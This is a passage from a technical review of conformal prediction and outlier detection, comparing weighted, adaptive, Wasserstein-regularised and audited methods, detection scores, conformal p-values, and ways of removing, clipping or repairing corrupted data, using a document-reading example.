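In the example, the right-hand side is 0.91/(0.01 × T) = 91/T. After 1,000 documents the miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target, and after 10,000 it is within 0.91 points. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets vary more in size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their tests, which gives a bound of about 18 points after 1,000 cases.

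They forecast the volatility of twelve stocks and report that the adaptive method did well on all of them. They show four in detail, chosen because a fixed threshold had clearly failed on them. For these four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance alone. One of the four was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On election data from about 3,000 counties, ordered from east to west, a fixed threshold lost coverage whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive one stayed near 90%. The results depend on the score. When they stopped dividing the stock forecast's error by the predicted volatility, coverage varied much more widely.

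The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary has chosen, but a long-run average gives no information about the next outlier. A method that outputs all four document types nine times and no type the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage but is useless. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls the guarantee weaker. The average can also be right while the method misses every court summons, as with the calibration set that contained outliers. If one document in five were a summons, the miss rate would never fall below 20%, because even a set with all four types would miss a summons. The proof excludes this case by assuming that a set with every possible answer can't miss.

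The correction also comes only after misses have occurred. Starting from 0.1, the working rate falls below zero only after twelve misses in a row. If a supplier sends a batch of twelve invoices in a confusing new layout, the method could miss all of them before it starts listing every type.

Someone has to supply the right answer soon after each prediction, because the update can't run without errₜ. Stock prices arrive the next day, but the right type of a document may become known only when a customer complains. Gibbs and Candès list delayed answers as an open problem. Unreported misses are arguably worse than late ones, since the rule would count them as hits. If customers report only a random half of the misses, the method steers the reported miss rate towards 10%, so the true miss rate moves towards 20%. The company could instead have a clerk check one document in twenty, chosen at random,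 and update only on those. But T is then the number of checked documents, so 10,000 documents yield T = 500 and a bound of 18 points.

### Training for a shift, and auditing after one

The methods so far leave the model as it is. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift*, change its training so that a later shift does less harm to coverage. They work with numerical predictions and start from the bound

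coverage gap ≤ √(2 × L × W)

The coverage gap is the difference between target and actual coverage in either direction. W is the Wasserstein distance between the calibration scores and the new scores, which is the average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. L is the highest density of the calibration scores. The method splits W into a part due to the change in inputs and a part due to the change in the relation between inputs and answers. It reduces the first part with the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues. For the second part, it adds a penalty to the training objective, with a factor β that sets the penalty's strength.

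Xu and colleagues prefer W to the total variation distance because W also reflects how far apart the scores are. In their tests, W tracked the actual coverage gap best on five of six datasets. But W can be the worse measure for rare outliers. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that L is 1, and 2% of the new scores jump by 0.5. W is then 0.01 and the bound allows a gap of 14 percentage points, although changing 2% of the scores can't lower coverage by more than 2 points.

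The six datasets covered wing noise, road traffic and the spread of epidemics. Xu and colleagues divided the wing data into three sources and each of the others into ten, and assumed new inputs would be an unknown mixture of those sources. Their method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2% on average across target coverages from 10% to 90%. Its prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method that makes sets large enough for any mixture of the sources.

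The worst-case method produces larger sets but keeps a guarantee, whereas the bound of Xu and colleagues depends on a distance that is unknown in advance. The sets of Xu and colleagues were also larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction, because the training penalty makes the model's predictions somewhat less accurate. On traffic data from Seattle, weighting without the new training gave worse coverage than no weighting, which is a reason for caution with weights when the answers may have changed too. The assumption about mixtures excludes a court summons, because it lies outside every mixture of the company's invoices and delivery notes.

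*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the shift has already happened and that a small sample of the new inputs has been labelled. The method leaves the old model unchanged and divides the sample in two. One part trains an audit model to predict whether the old model's top answer is right, using the input, the old model's confidence and, where available, the distance from the training data. The other part is the calibration set.

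The two models are easy to combine when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the old model gives "invoice" a probability of 0.97, but the audit model estimates that the old model is right on only 70% of such documents. The method replaces 0.97 with 0.70, gives "not an invoice" 0.30, and runs ordinary conformal prediction on the corrected probabilities. Average coverage holds because the calibration cases now come from the new population, so recalibrating the old model on those cases would also achieve it. The audit model is used to make the prediction sets larger where the old model is weak.

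In another version, the analyst groups inputs by the audit model's estimate, for instance above and below 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the method guarantees coverage in each of the six overlapping groups. Because the groups depend on estimated reliability, a confident error by the audit model can still put a hard document among the easy ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee for groups based on true reliability weakens as such errors become more common. On synthetic and real data, they report that the method covered difficult cases better than existing methods but produced larger sets.

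The small sample is the obvious weakness when outliers are rare. If the company labels 200 new documents and 2% of them are summonses, the 100 that train the audit model will include two summonses on average, with a 13% chance of including none.

### The methods compared

| Method | What must be known | What the limit covers | What is lost | A first court summons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | How much more or less common each kind of input has become | Average coverage over the new mix, if answers to given inputs are unchanged | Effective sample size | All four types, or a normal-looking set if software caps the weights |
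| Fixed weights with a distance penalty | Roughly how the inputs change, plus recent labelled cases | Average coverage minus the penalty | Effective sample size and up to the full penalty in coverage | The penalty can exceed the target, so no limit remains |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The right answer soon after each prediction | The long-run share of misses | Any guarantee for a single case | The threshold moves only after the miss |
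| Wasserstein-regularised conformal prediction | Several training sources that can be mixed to give the new inputs, plus unlabelled new inputs | The coverage gap, up to a bound that depends on an unknown distance | Accuracy and small sets | Outside the assumed mixtures |
| Audited conformal prediction | A small labelled sample of the new population | Average coverage over that population, or coverage in groups by estimated reliability | Labelling effort and part of the sample | A larger set if the audit model notices, with no guarantee that it will |

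Weighting is the quickest remedy for the switch to phones, since the company needs only the new share of photographs and can begin on the first day. Once it has labelled a few hundred new documents, it can calibrate on those directly and no longer has to assume that nothing else has changed. That assumption would be wrong if, say, the tax office redefined travel expenses in the same month. Fresh labels would reflect the new definition, so the adaptive and audited methods can adjust to both changes.

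## Detecting outliers and the misses a detector leaves

None of the methods for handling a changed stream reliably stops the first court summons. The company could instead try to recognise such a document before anyone uses the reader's answer. An outlier detector scores each input, and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Stranger inputs should score higher. An ordinary input that the detector flags is a false alarm, and an outlier it doesn't flag is a miss.

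Raising the threshold trades false alarms for misses. Suppose the scores of ordinary documents follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers score 2 higher on average with the same spread. For 10,000 documents, 200 of them outliers, the company can then choose between outcomes like these:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,800 ordinary documents | Misses among 200 outliers | Share of flags that are outliers |
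|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 47 | 14% |
| 5% | 490 | 72 | 21% |
| 1% | 98 | 126 | 43% |

Most flags are false alarms in every row, because ordinary documents are 49 times as common as outliers.

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The invented detector has an AUROC of 0.92, which sounds much better than 72 misses in 200. Another common measure is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its chance level is 95%, the share of outliers a detector would miss if it flagged 5% of inputs at random.

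### Four scores and how they fail

A classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits f into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_k)

The oldest common score for neural networks, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the highest of these probabilities. A low value marks a possible outlier. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if an invoice gets logits of 10, 4, 3 and 2 for the four document types, and a summons gets 5, −1, −2 and −3, the top probability is 99.6% for both.

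The energy score, from 2020, keeps the information about the overall level:

E = −log Σ exp(f_k)

The energy is −10.0 for the invoice and −5.0 for the summons, and an input with higher energy is more likely to be an outlier. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) still uses energy as its standard detection score. The score fails when an outlier has the features that the classifier relies on. A summons that names an amount and a deadline might get a logit of 10 for "reminder", which would make its energy look ordinary too.

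Detectors often miss outliers in image recognition, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 classifiers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. At a 5% false-alarm rate, scores based on logits missed more than 60% of outliers on average. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did about as well as chance. They also went wrong on ordinary images that show several objects, because the classifier is unsure which one to name. The AUROC for telling these images from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

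A third score measures distance. Just before the logits, the network represents an input as a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2018, compares the features z with the average features μ_c of each class in the training data:

distance = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, and 16 if it is 0.5.

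A distance-based detector can't find an outlier if the network never learned the features that set it apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require it to tell cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score then detected dogs as outliers with an AUROC of only 0.537. Even when the network has learned useful features, many irrelevant ones can obscure them. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but Li and colleagues needed examples of the outliers to find those directions. The best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on two others.

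A detector can also use a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of ordinary inputs, then flag inputs where the density is low. By 2019, several groups had found that such models can assign outliers a higher density than ordinary images. One reason is that the input with the highest density may not be typical. If each of a million pixels on a page independently has a 5% chance of being black, the most probable page is blank, although an ordinary page has about 50,000 black pixels. The detector would therefore miss a failed scan that came out blank, because it would have the highest density.

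Li and colleagues also show that even a perfect estimate of p(x) can detect outliers less well than another score. In their example, each input is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for ordinary inputs and 2 for outliers. Using the exact density of the ordinary inputs as the score gives an AUROC of 0.86, whereas using the number itself gives 0.92. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the density score misses 48% of outliers instead of 36%, because half of its false alarms are unusually low numbers, a range that contains hardly any outliers. The ideal score is the ratio p(x | outlier) / p(x), but calculating the numerator requires knowing something about the outliers.

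### Attempts to repair the scores

Ordinary data leave out the outliers, so a method called outlier exposure adds examples of them to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. For the company, that could mean a reader that detects more summonses but misreads photographed invoices it used to get right.

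Adding an "anything else" class has a narrower effect. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in that class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice.

Another approach is to train several models, or estimate a range of plausible parameters for one, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of an outlier. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, even though outliers are still possible. Detection did get worse with more data in their experiment, but they varied only the last layer of a network, on top of fixed features. Separately trained networks that agree on every ordinary input could still disagree about an outlier such as a summons, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the objection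 applies to ensembles of such networks.

Karzanov and Detyniecki train with artificial outliers instead of real ones. They find directions v in which the training features barely vary and place the artificial outliers at μ + αv, where μ is the average of the features. They choose α so that the Mahalanobis score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of a calibration set's scores. Training then pushes the energies of real features and artificial outliers apart. They designed the method for outliers close to the training data, such as an unfamiliar breed shown to a classifier of animal breeds, and report that it beat earlier methods on tests of this kind. It probably helps less with a summons whose features coincide with those of a reminder, because the artificial outliers lie at the edge of the ordinary features rather than among them.

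### Conformal p-values and the false-alarm rate

However bad a score is, the company can limit its false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a method that needs only a calibration set of n ordinary cases. If high scores mark strange inputs, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

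If the calibration set has 99 ordinary documents and two of them score higher than the new document, the new document's p-value is 3/100. As in the proof of coverage, a new ordinary document's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so flagging every document with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Like coverage, that rate is an average over calibration sets, and with 99 documents a single set could easily give 3% or 7%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that raises the p-values enough for the limit to hold for the company's own calibration set at a chosen confidence level. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Raising the p-values also makes the detector flag fewer real outliers.

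A clerk who checks the flags may care more about what share of them is false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits that share on average. It sorts the p-values of m documents, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k documents with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flags at or below α, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

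The procedure needs a large calibration set, though. With 99 calibration documents, no p-value can be below 0.01. At α = 10% with 10,000 new documents, the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 1,000 of them reached that minimum, and only 200 are outliers. With 9,999 calibration documents, the minimum drops to 0.0001, and only ten documents would need to reach it.

The shared calibration set does invalidate some other tests, such as Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a whole batch to test whether it contains any outliers. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for this.

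None of this limits the miss rate. Suppose the score is a random number unrelated to the document. The p-values are still valid and the false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the detector misses 95% of outliers because it flags them at the same 5% rate. If a score makes summonses look more ordinary than invoices, the detector can miss all of them. The calibration set can't reveal this because it contains no summonses. The doctoral thesis *Screening Out-of-Distribution Inputs for Reliable AI Predictions* (2023) likewise guarantees limits on false alarms but not on misses.

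The company can estimate the miss rate for a kind of outlier it has already collected. If the detector catches all of 100 randomly chosen summonses, the miss rate for summonses from the same source is below 3% with 95% confidence. That figure doesn't apply to a new kind of document.

### What theory says about misses

Perhaps a cleverer method could learn from ordinary examples alone to catch outliers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) sets out when this is possible. Roughly, detection is learnable if the error approaches that of the best available rule as the ordinary examples accumulate, whatever outliers turn up later. If π is the share of outliers, this requires that

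lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest error on ordinary inputs + π × lowest error on outliers

A single rule has to be about as good as possible on both ordinary inputs and outliers. No rule can do that if the two overlap. Suppose some pro-forma invoices, which the company counts as outliers, look exactly like real invoices when scanned. Accepting those scans causes misses, and flagging them causes false alarms. The better choice depends on how common pro-forma invoices are, which the ordinary examples don't show.

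Outlier detection may not be learnable even when outliers and ordinary inputs are completely separate. For one such setting, the paper proves that detection is learnable only if the method can choose from every possible rule except the one that flags everything. With 20 possible inputs, that means 1,048,575 rules. For scanned pages, a network of fixed size can represent far fewer rules than this condition requires.

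Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every distribution, from non-uniform learnability, where the size needed may depend on the distribution. Several negative results become positive when only non-uniform learnability is required.

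Suppose, for illustration, that the company's ordinary documents come in a finite number of layouts and outliers never share one. A detector that flags every layout it hasn't seen before never misses an outlier, and its false alarms eventually stop as it sees more ordinary documents. If there are 50 equally common layouts, 500 examples almost certainly include any given one. But if the company doesn't know how many layouts exist, it can't tell when it has enough examples, so it has no error limit for any particular day.

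In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) nevertheless claim a guarantee on misses. They work with agents that learn by trial and reward, such as a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Their detector uses several neural networks to reconstruct each new state of the simulation from the previous one, and a large error suggests an outlier. They sort the errors recorded in the training environment and set the threshold at the position given by a share δ. The detector raises an alarm if no network's error is below the threshold. They say this guarantees that it detects a share 1 − δ of outliers.

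The calibration data contain no outliers, so the guarantee also depends on an assumption the paper doesn't state, that outliers produce errors at least as large as those of ordinary transitions. This assumption fails when an outlier looks ordinary. With δ = 0.05 and one network, the threshold lies below 95% of the ordinary errors, so the detector also flags 95% of ordinary transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and they use five networks to reduce them. But an alarm then requires all five errors to be above the threshold, which also makes outliers harder to detect. Even under the unstated assumption, the guaranteed detection rate could fall from 95% to 75%.

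Over 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments, the detector's overall AUROC was between 0.759 and 0.875, which was 0.012 to 0.076 higher than the best of four earlier detectors. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the inputs across all thresholds, so these results don't test the promised detection rate.

Prashant and Easwaran's earlier paper, *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, has a similar gap. They set out to limit how often a detector for driving images accepts an outlier. They assume that the calibration data are exchangeable, that the data met in use come from the same distribution as the training data, and that the data have regularities a model can learn. They recognise that sampling outliers is infeasible, so they sample from the model's learned distribution of ordinary images and count how many the detector flags. In the largest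 run, it flagged 43,235 of a million samples, which gave an error limit of 4.33%. Those flags are false alarms, so the limit applies to the false-alarm rate and not to the miss rate.

### Outliers that the model reads correctly

A detector that never missed an outlier would still let errors through. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should find the inputs a model gets wrong, and that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error. When they brightened photographs in successive steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The photographs don't become outliers at any obvious step. A detector that rejected those brightened by one step would reject about four correct answers for every error it stopped.

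One experiment used the true labels to simulate a perfect outlier detector on 27 sets of outliers and two types of network. When the outliers belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the outliers were altered or deliberately manipulated images.

The share of errors that an outlier detector misses depends on how common outliers are. In the document example, the reader makes 98 errors on ordinary documents and 100 on outliers. A perfect detector would flag all 200 outliers, stopping 100 errors but also holding back 100 correct answers. The 98 errors on ordinary documents, almost half of the total, would remain.

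Li and colleagues also think that detectors measure the wrong thing, but while Guérin and colleagues want to predict errors, they want to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. They consider a classifier's uncertainty a bad guide to that probability. The two aims conflict over an ordinary image that shows both a cat and a dog. Li and colleagues would count flagging it as a false alarm, but the flag may well be useful for Guérin and colleagues' purpose, since the classifier could easily pick the wrong animal. So some of the results that Li and colleagues count against uncertainty scores are not failures for a company that only wants fewer wrong answers.

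Defenders of outlier detection can reasonably reply that the company already knows about the 98 remaining errors and has allowed for them, because a tester can measure the error rate on ordinary documents in advance. These errors are 1% of the 9,800 ordinary documents, within the agreed limit of 1.5%. The measurement assumes that incoming documents resemble the tested ones, and the detector's job is to flag those that don't. When an input is of a new kind, the classifier has no right answer to give, so a correct flag never discards a good one. The experiments of Guérin and colleagues confirm this for new classes.

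The reply works for summonses but is much weaker for photographed invoices, many of which the reader gets right. For invoices, the company should judge a detector by how many errors it stops and how many correct answers it holds back. When Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, the comparisons came out differently for finding outliers than for finding errors, so the choice of measure can change which detector looks best. Most detectors can serve either purpose without modification, and those built on the model's training data may improve if engineers first remove the examples that the model gets wrong. For one detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision.

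### Outliers for a language model trained on the web

A court summons is plainly an outlier for a document-reading model trained only on invoices and delivery notes, but the training data of a language model trained on much of the web probably include thousands of them. The language model's training distribution is so broad, and usually so poorly documented, that it is hard to tell whether a single document is far outside it. A form introduced after the training data were collected, or a company's private codes, might still be outliers, but the company can seldom check whether the data included something similar.

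The model's own probabilities don't resolve this. A language model calculates a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or parts of words), so long texts get tiny values however familiar they are. A text of 2,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each gets 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, far lower than the value of about 2⁻³³² for 100 tokens of near-gibberish at 0.1 each. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length. But the standard legal phrases in a summons are easier to predict than the amounts and reference numbers in an invoice, so the summons could still look more ordinary.

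Defining outliers by the task is more practical. Bates and colleagues call an input an outlier if it doesn't come from the same distribution as a chosen reference set, and the company can use its own past invoices, credit notes, delivery notes and reminders as that set. A summons is then an outlier whether or not the language model's training data included similar documents. Conformal p-values work with this definition because they require no knowledge of the training data. Guérin and colleagues mention an alternative definition based on errors, in which a group of inputs is outside the distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That suits photographed invoices as a group, but it can't classify a single document.

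Detection can be very poor even when the task is well defined. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model from 2020, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 96.3%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of examples from SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, and more than 92% from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. Flagging examples at random would miss 95%. The SNLI misses are less alarming than they look, because SNLI uses the same three labels and BART may have judged many of those pairs correctly. BART is also tiny by current standards, and its miss rates can't be used to predict a recent model's.

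Evidence from images suggests that broader training improves outlier detection but leaves it imperfect. Li and colleagues examined DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images from across the internet. They trained a linear classifier on the model's features to distinguish ordinary images from images of new classes. Its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best ordinary detector, which had seen no outliers, did worse. They call the 5 points irreducible for any method that uses these features, which is too strong because a curved boundary might separate the images better than the classifier's straight one. Learning a curved boundary would still require examples of the outliers.

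## Removing, clipping or repairing outliers

Once a detector has flagged a data point, the company can delete it, clip it (replace a value beyond some cutoff with the cutoff), or repair it by filling in a more plausible value. All three alter the data and can void an error limit without visible sign. To keep a conformal limit, the company has to treat calibration cases exactly as it treats new inputs, because cleaning only one of the two sets breaks exchangeability.

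### Deleting the worst calibration cases

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 documents, and an analyst deletes the 50 with the highest scores, assuming they are scanning faults. The threshold for 90% coverage is now the 856th smallest of the remaining 950 scores. Because all the deleted scores were at the top, it is also the 856th smallest of the original 1,000. New documents still include the kind the analyst deleted, so the threshold covers only 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of new documents, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. A check against the cleaned calibration set would still show 90% coverage.

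Clipping the same 50 scores to the value of the 950th would have done no harm, because it would have left the original threshold, the 901st score, unchanged.

The analyst can't make the same deletion among new documents, because the score depends on the right answer, which nobody knows yet. A rule that uses only the scan avoids this problem. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) analyses a procedure that keeps a calibration case only if a separate anomaly score is below a cut-off chosen without the calibration set. If the anomaly score depends only on the scan, and the company withholds its answer for every new document that scores above the same cut-off, the remaining documents are exchangeable, and coverage is at least 90% for the new documents that get an answer.

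Deletion would also have been right if all 50 cases had been faults of the calibration set alone, such as a clerk's wrong labels. But a high score doesn't prove that. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, tested the effect on outlier detectors for images. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1% but let outliers make up 5% of the supposedly ordinary calibration images. The results are averages over six datasets:

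| Cleaning of the calibration set | False-alarm rate | Outliers caught, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the 5% with the highest scores | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Label the 50 highest and delete only the real outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Delete all outliers (impossible in practice) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the top 5% removed the right number of images, but some of them were ordinary, and the false-alarm rate rose to more than three times the target. The detector caught more outliers only because it flagged more images overall. Labelling 50 images gave most of the benefit of perfect cleaning. The proof for that method is approximate, and for a false-alarm target of 1% it requires that the labelled images make up at most about 1% of the calibration set, so 50 labels need a set of at least about 5,000 cases.

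Analysts make a similar mistake when they fit a straight line to data, remove apparent outliers, and then calculate confidence intervals as if the remaining points were the original data. Chen and Bien (2017) call this "detect-and-forget" in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*. In a simulation with 19 normal points and one shifted point, the usual 95% intervals were accurate when the shifted point was far from the others. When it was closer, the intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, because the analyst sometimes removed a genuine point. Chen and Bien correct the intervals by including the removal step in the calculation.

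### Corrupted cases left in the calibration set

Corrupted cases left in the calibration data can make the answer sets too large to be useful. Suppose the reader correctly gives "invoice" a probability of 0.97 and "reminder" 0.01, but a clerk has labelled the document as a reminder. The document's score is then 0.99 instead of 0.03. If nine of 99 calibration documents are mislabelled this way, the threshold (the 90th smallest score) is the highest of the 90 correct scores. If ten are mislabelled, the threshold is 0.99, and the set for a new document includes every type with a probability of at least 0.01.

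The earlier bound by Barber and colleagues shows that a few corrupted calibration cases can't raise the miss rate much, but it doesn't limit the size of the prediction sets. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured both miss rate and set size on simulated data with five classes, after replacing 20% of the training and calibration labels with random ones. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 95.1% and 98.9% of clean test cases, depending on the dataset and model, and its sets contained about three of the five classes on average.

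Clarkson and colleagues estimated how far the wrong labels had raised the threshold and lowered it to compensate. For one neural network, this reduced coverage from 98.9% to 91.5% and the average prediction set from 2.7 classes to 1.5. The correction requires knowing the rate and pattern of the wrong labels. The researchers admit that assuming a known rate isn't very realistic, although an upper limit may be available.

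Corrupted labels can also make the sets too small. If a clerk accepts the reader's suggestions without checking, the labels match the reader's output even where it is wrong. This makes the scores too low, and therefore the threshold too. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves that contamination can raise or lower coverage.

### How much bad data an estimate can bear

Statisticians measure resistance to outliers by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) traces the idea to Hampel in 1971 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

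Suppose an invoice reader processes five invoices for 1,180, 1,190, 1,200, 1,210 and 1,220 euros. It loses the decimal point on the largest, turning 1,220 into 122,000, then makes the same error on the second largest, and then on the third. In this example, the trimmed mean leaves out the lowest and highest values, and the clipped mean counts any value above 2,000 as 2,000.

| Misread invoices | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Clipped mean |
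|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 25,356 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,356 |
| 2 | 49,314 | 41,130 | 1,200 | 1,514 |
| 3 | 73,074 | 80,730 | 120,000 | 1,674 |

The breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean, 2/5 for the trimmed mean and 3/5 for the median. As the list grows, it approaches zero for the mean and one half for the median. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), one half is the highest possible for any estimate that shifts with the data when the same amount is added to every value. Clipping prevents large errors caused by values that are too high, but someone has to choose the limit of 2,000 beforehand, and a genuine invoice for 120,000 would also count as 2,000.

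The median is less precise than the mean on clean data, needing about 57% more values for the same precision if they follow a normal distribution. But an outlier can distort the mean enough to escape detection, as *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the list with one misread invoice, the 122,000 raises both the mean and the standard deviation so much that it is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule misses it. With five values, no single outlier can exceed 1.8, however large it is. The 122,000 is 120,800 from the median, while the typical distance from the median is 10.

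A conformal threshold also has a breakdown point. It is about 10% for 90% coverage, as in the example with ten wrong labels among 99 documents, but only about 1.5% for a miss rate of 1.5%. A stricter limit therefore needs a cleaner calibration set. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) reduces this sensitivity by splitting the calibration set into several parts, computing a threshold from each, and keeping only the answers that appear in a majority of the resulting prediction sets. With five parts, two corrupted cases can spoil at most two of the five prediction sets. But each part has fewer cases, which makes its threshold less precise.

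### Repairing single fields

Throwing away a whole case is wasteful if only one field is wrong. If a form has 15 fields and each has an independent 10% chance of corruption, 79% of forms contain at least one corrupted field. Imputation instead replaces the wrong field with an estimate, such as the field's average in the training data.

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) proves that if an imputation procedure treats all cases alike when filling blank fields, the cases remain exchangeable, so average coverage holds whatever caused the blanks. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) shows that coverage can still be lower for some patterns of blanks than for others. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) gives a method without imputation that, for each field, guarantees the target coverage among the cases missing that field, provided that every pattern of blanks can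 occur.

Corrupted fields are harder to handle because the company creates the blanks itself. It erases fields that look wrong on the new form, but the calibration forms may have no such faults. *Conformal Prediction with Cellwise Outliers* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with detect-then-impute conformal prediction. Suppose a model uses 15 fields on an invoice to predict how many days payment will take. The simpler of the paper's two main methods works as follows.

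1. Run a detector on each field of the new invoice, and erase the fields that it flags.
2. Fill in the erased fields and make the prediction.
3. On each calibration invoice, erase the fields flagged on the new invoice, as well as any that the detector flags on the calibration invoice itself. Fill them in the same way.
4. Predict the payment time for each of these altered calibration invoices, and use the errors to set the width of the interval for the new one.

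The fields erased from the new invoice also have to be erased from the calibration invoices, because a repaired field carries less information. Suppose 90% of predictions are within 5 days when the model has the amount, but only within 12 days when it doesn't. Calibrating on complete invoices would then give an interval of ±5 days where ±12 is necessary. Each calibration invoice's own flagged fields have to be erased too, because the detector flags some genuine but extreme values on new invoices, and the calibration errors have to include the effect of losing them. When Peng and colleagues left out this second step, coverage fell below 90% in simulations where the corrupted values were close to ordinary ones.

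The treatment is still not quite equal, because each calibration invoice loses the fields flagged on either invoice, while the new invoice loses only its own flagged fields. The second method, joint detection-imputation, therefore pairs the new invoice with one calibration invoice at a time and erases from both any field flagged on either. The prediction for the new invoice then varies from pair to pair. For each pair, the method subtracts the calibration error from this prediction to get a lower end and adds it to get an upper end. The final interval runs from a low percentile of the lower ends to a high percentile of the upper ends.

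The guarantee for this method is coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% when the nominal miss rate α is 10%. To see where the factor of two comes from, take 99 calibration invoices and one new one. The interval can miss only if the new invoice has a larger error than at least 90 of the 99 others. In ordinary conformal prediction, all 100 errors form a single ranking, so only ten invoices could be in that position. Here the errors change with the erased fields, and invoice A can have a larger error than B, B than C, and C than A. Call an invoice extreme if its error is larger in at least 90 of its comparisons. It can then fail to have the larger error in at most nine. Among s extreme invoices there are s(s − 1)/2 comparisons, and in each at least one of the two fails, so

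s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 9s, which gives s ≤ 19

By exchangeability, the new invoice is extreme with a probability of at most 19 in 100, just below 2α.

A more cautious version restores the 90% guarantee by erasing a field from every invoice if the detector flags it on any of them. The intervals become wider because fewer fields remain. If the detector flags 5% of genuine values, a given field has only a 0.6% chance of remaining after 100 invoices are checked.

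Both guarantees assume that the detector judges each field separately and finds every corrupted one. Peng and colleagues prove that if a corrupted value remains, no method of this form can guarantee coverage for every model and distribution with intervals of limited width. If the model adds one day for every 100 euros, an undetected misreading of 1,200 as 120,000 changes the prediction by 1,188 days. A lower detection threshold makes such a miss less likely but erases more genuine values.

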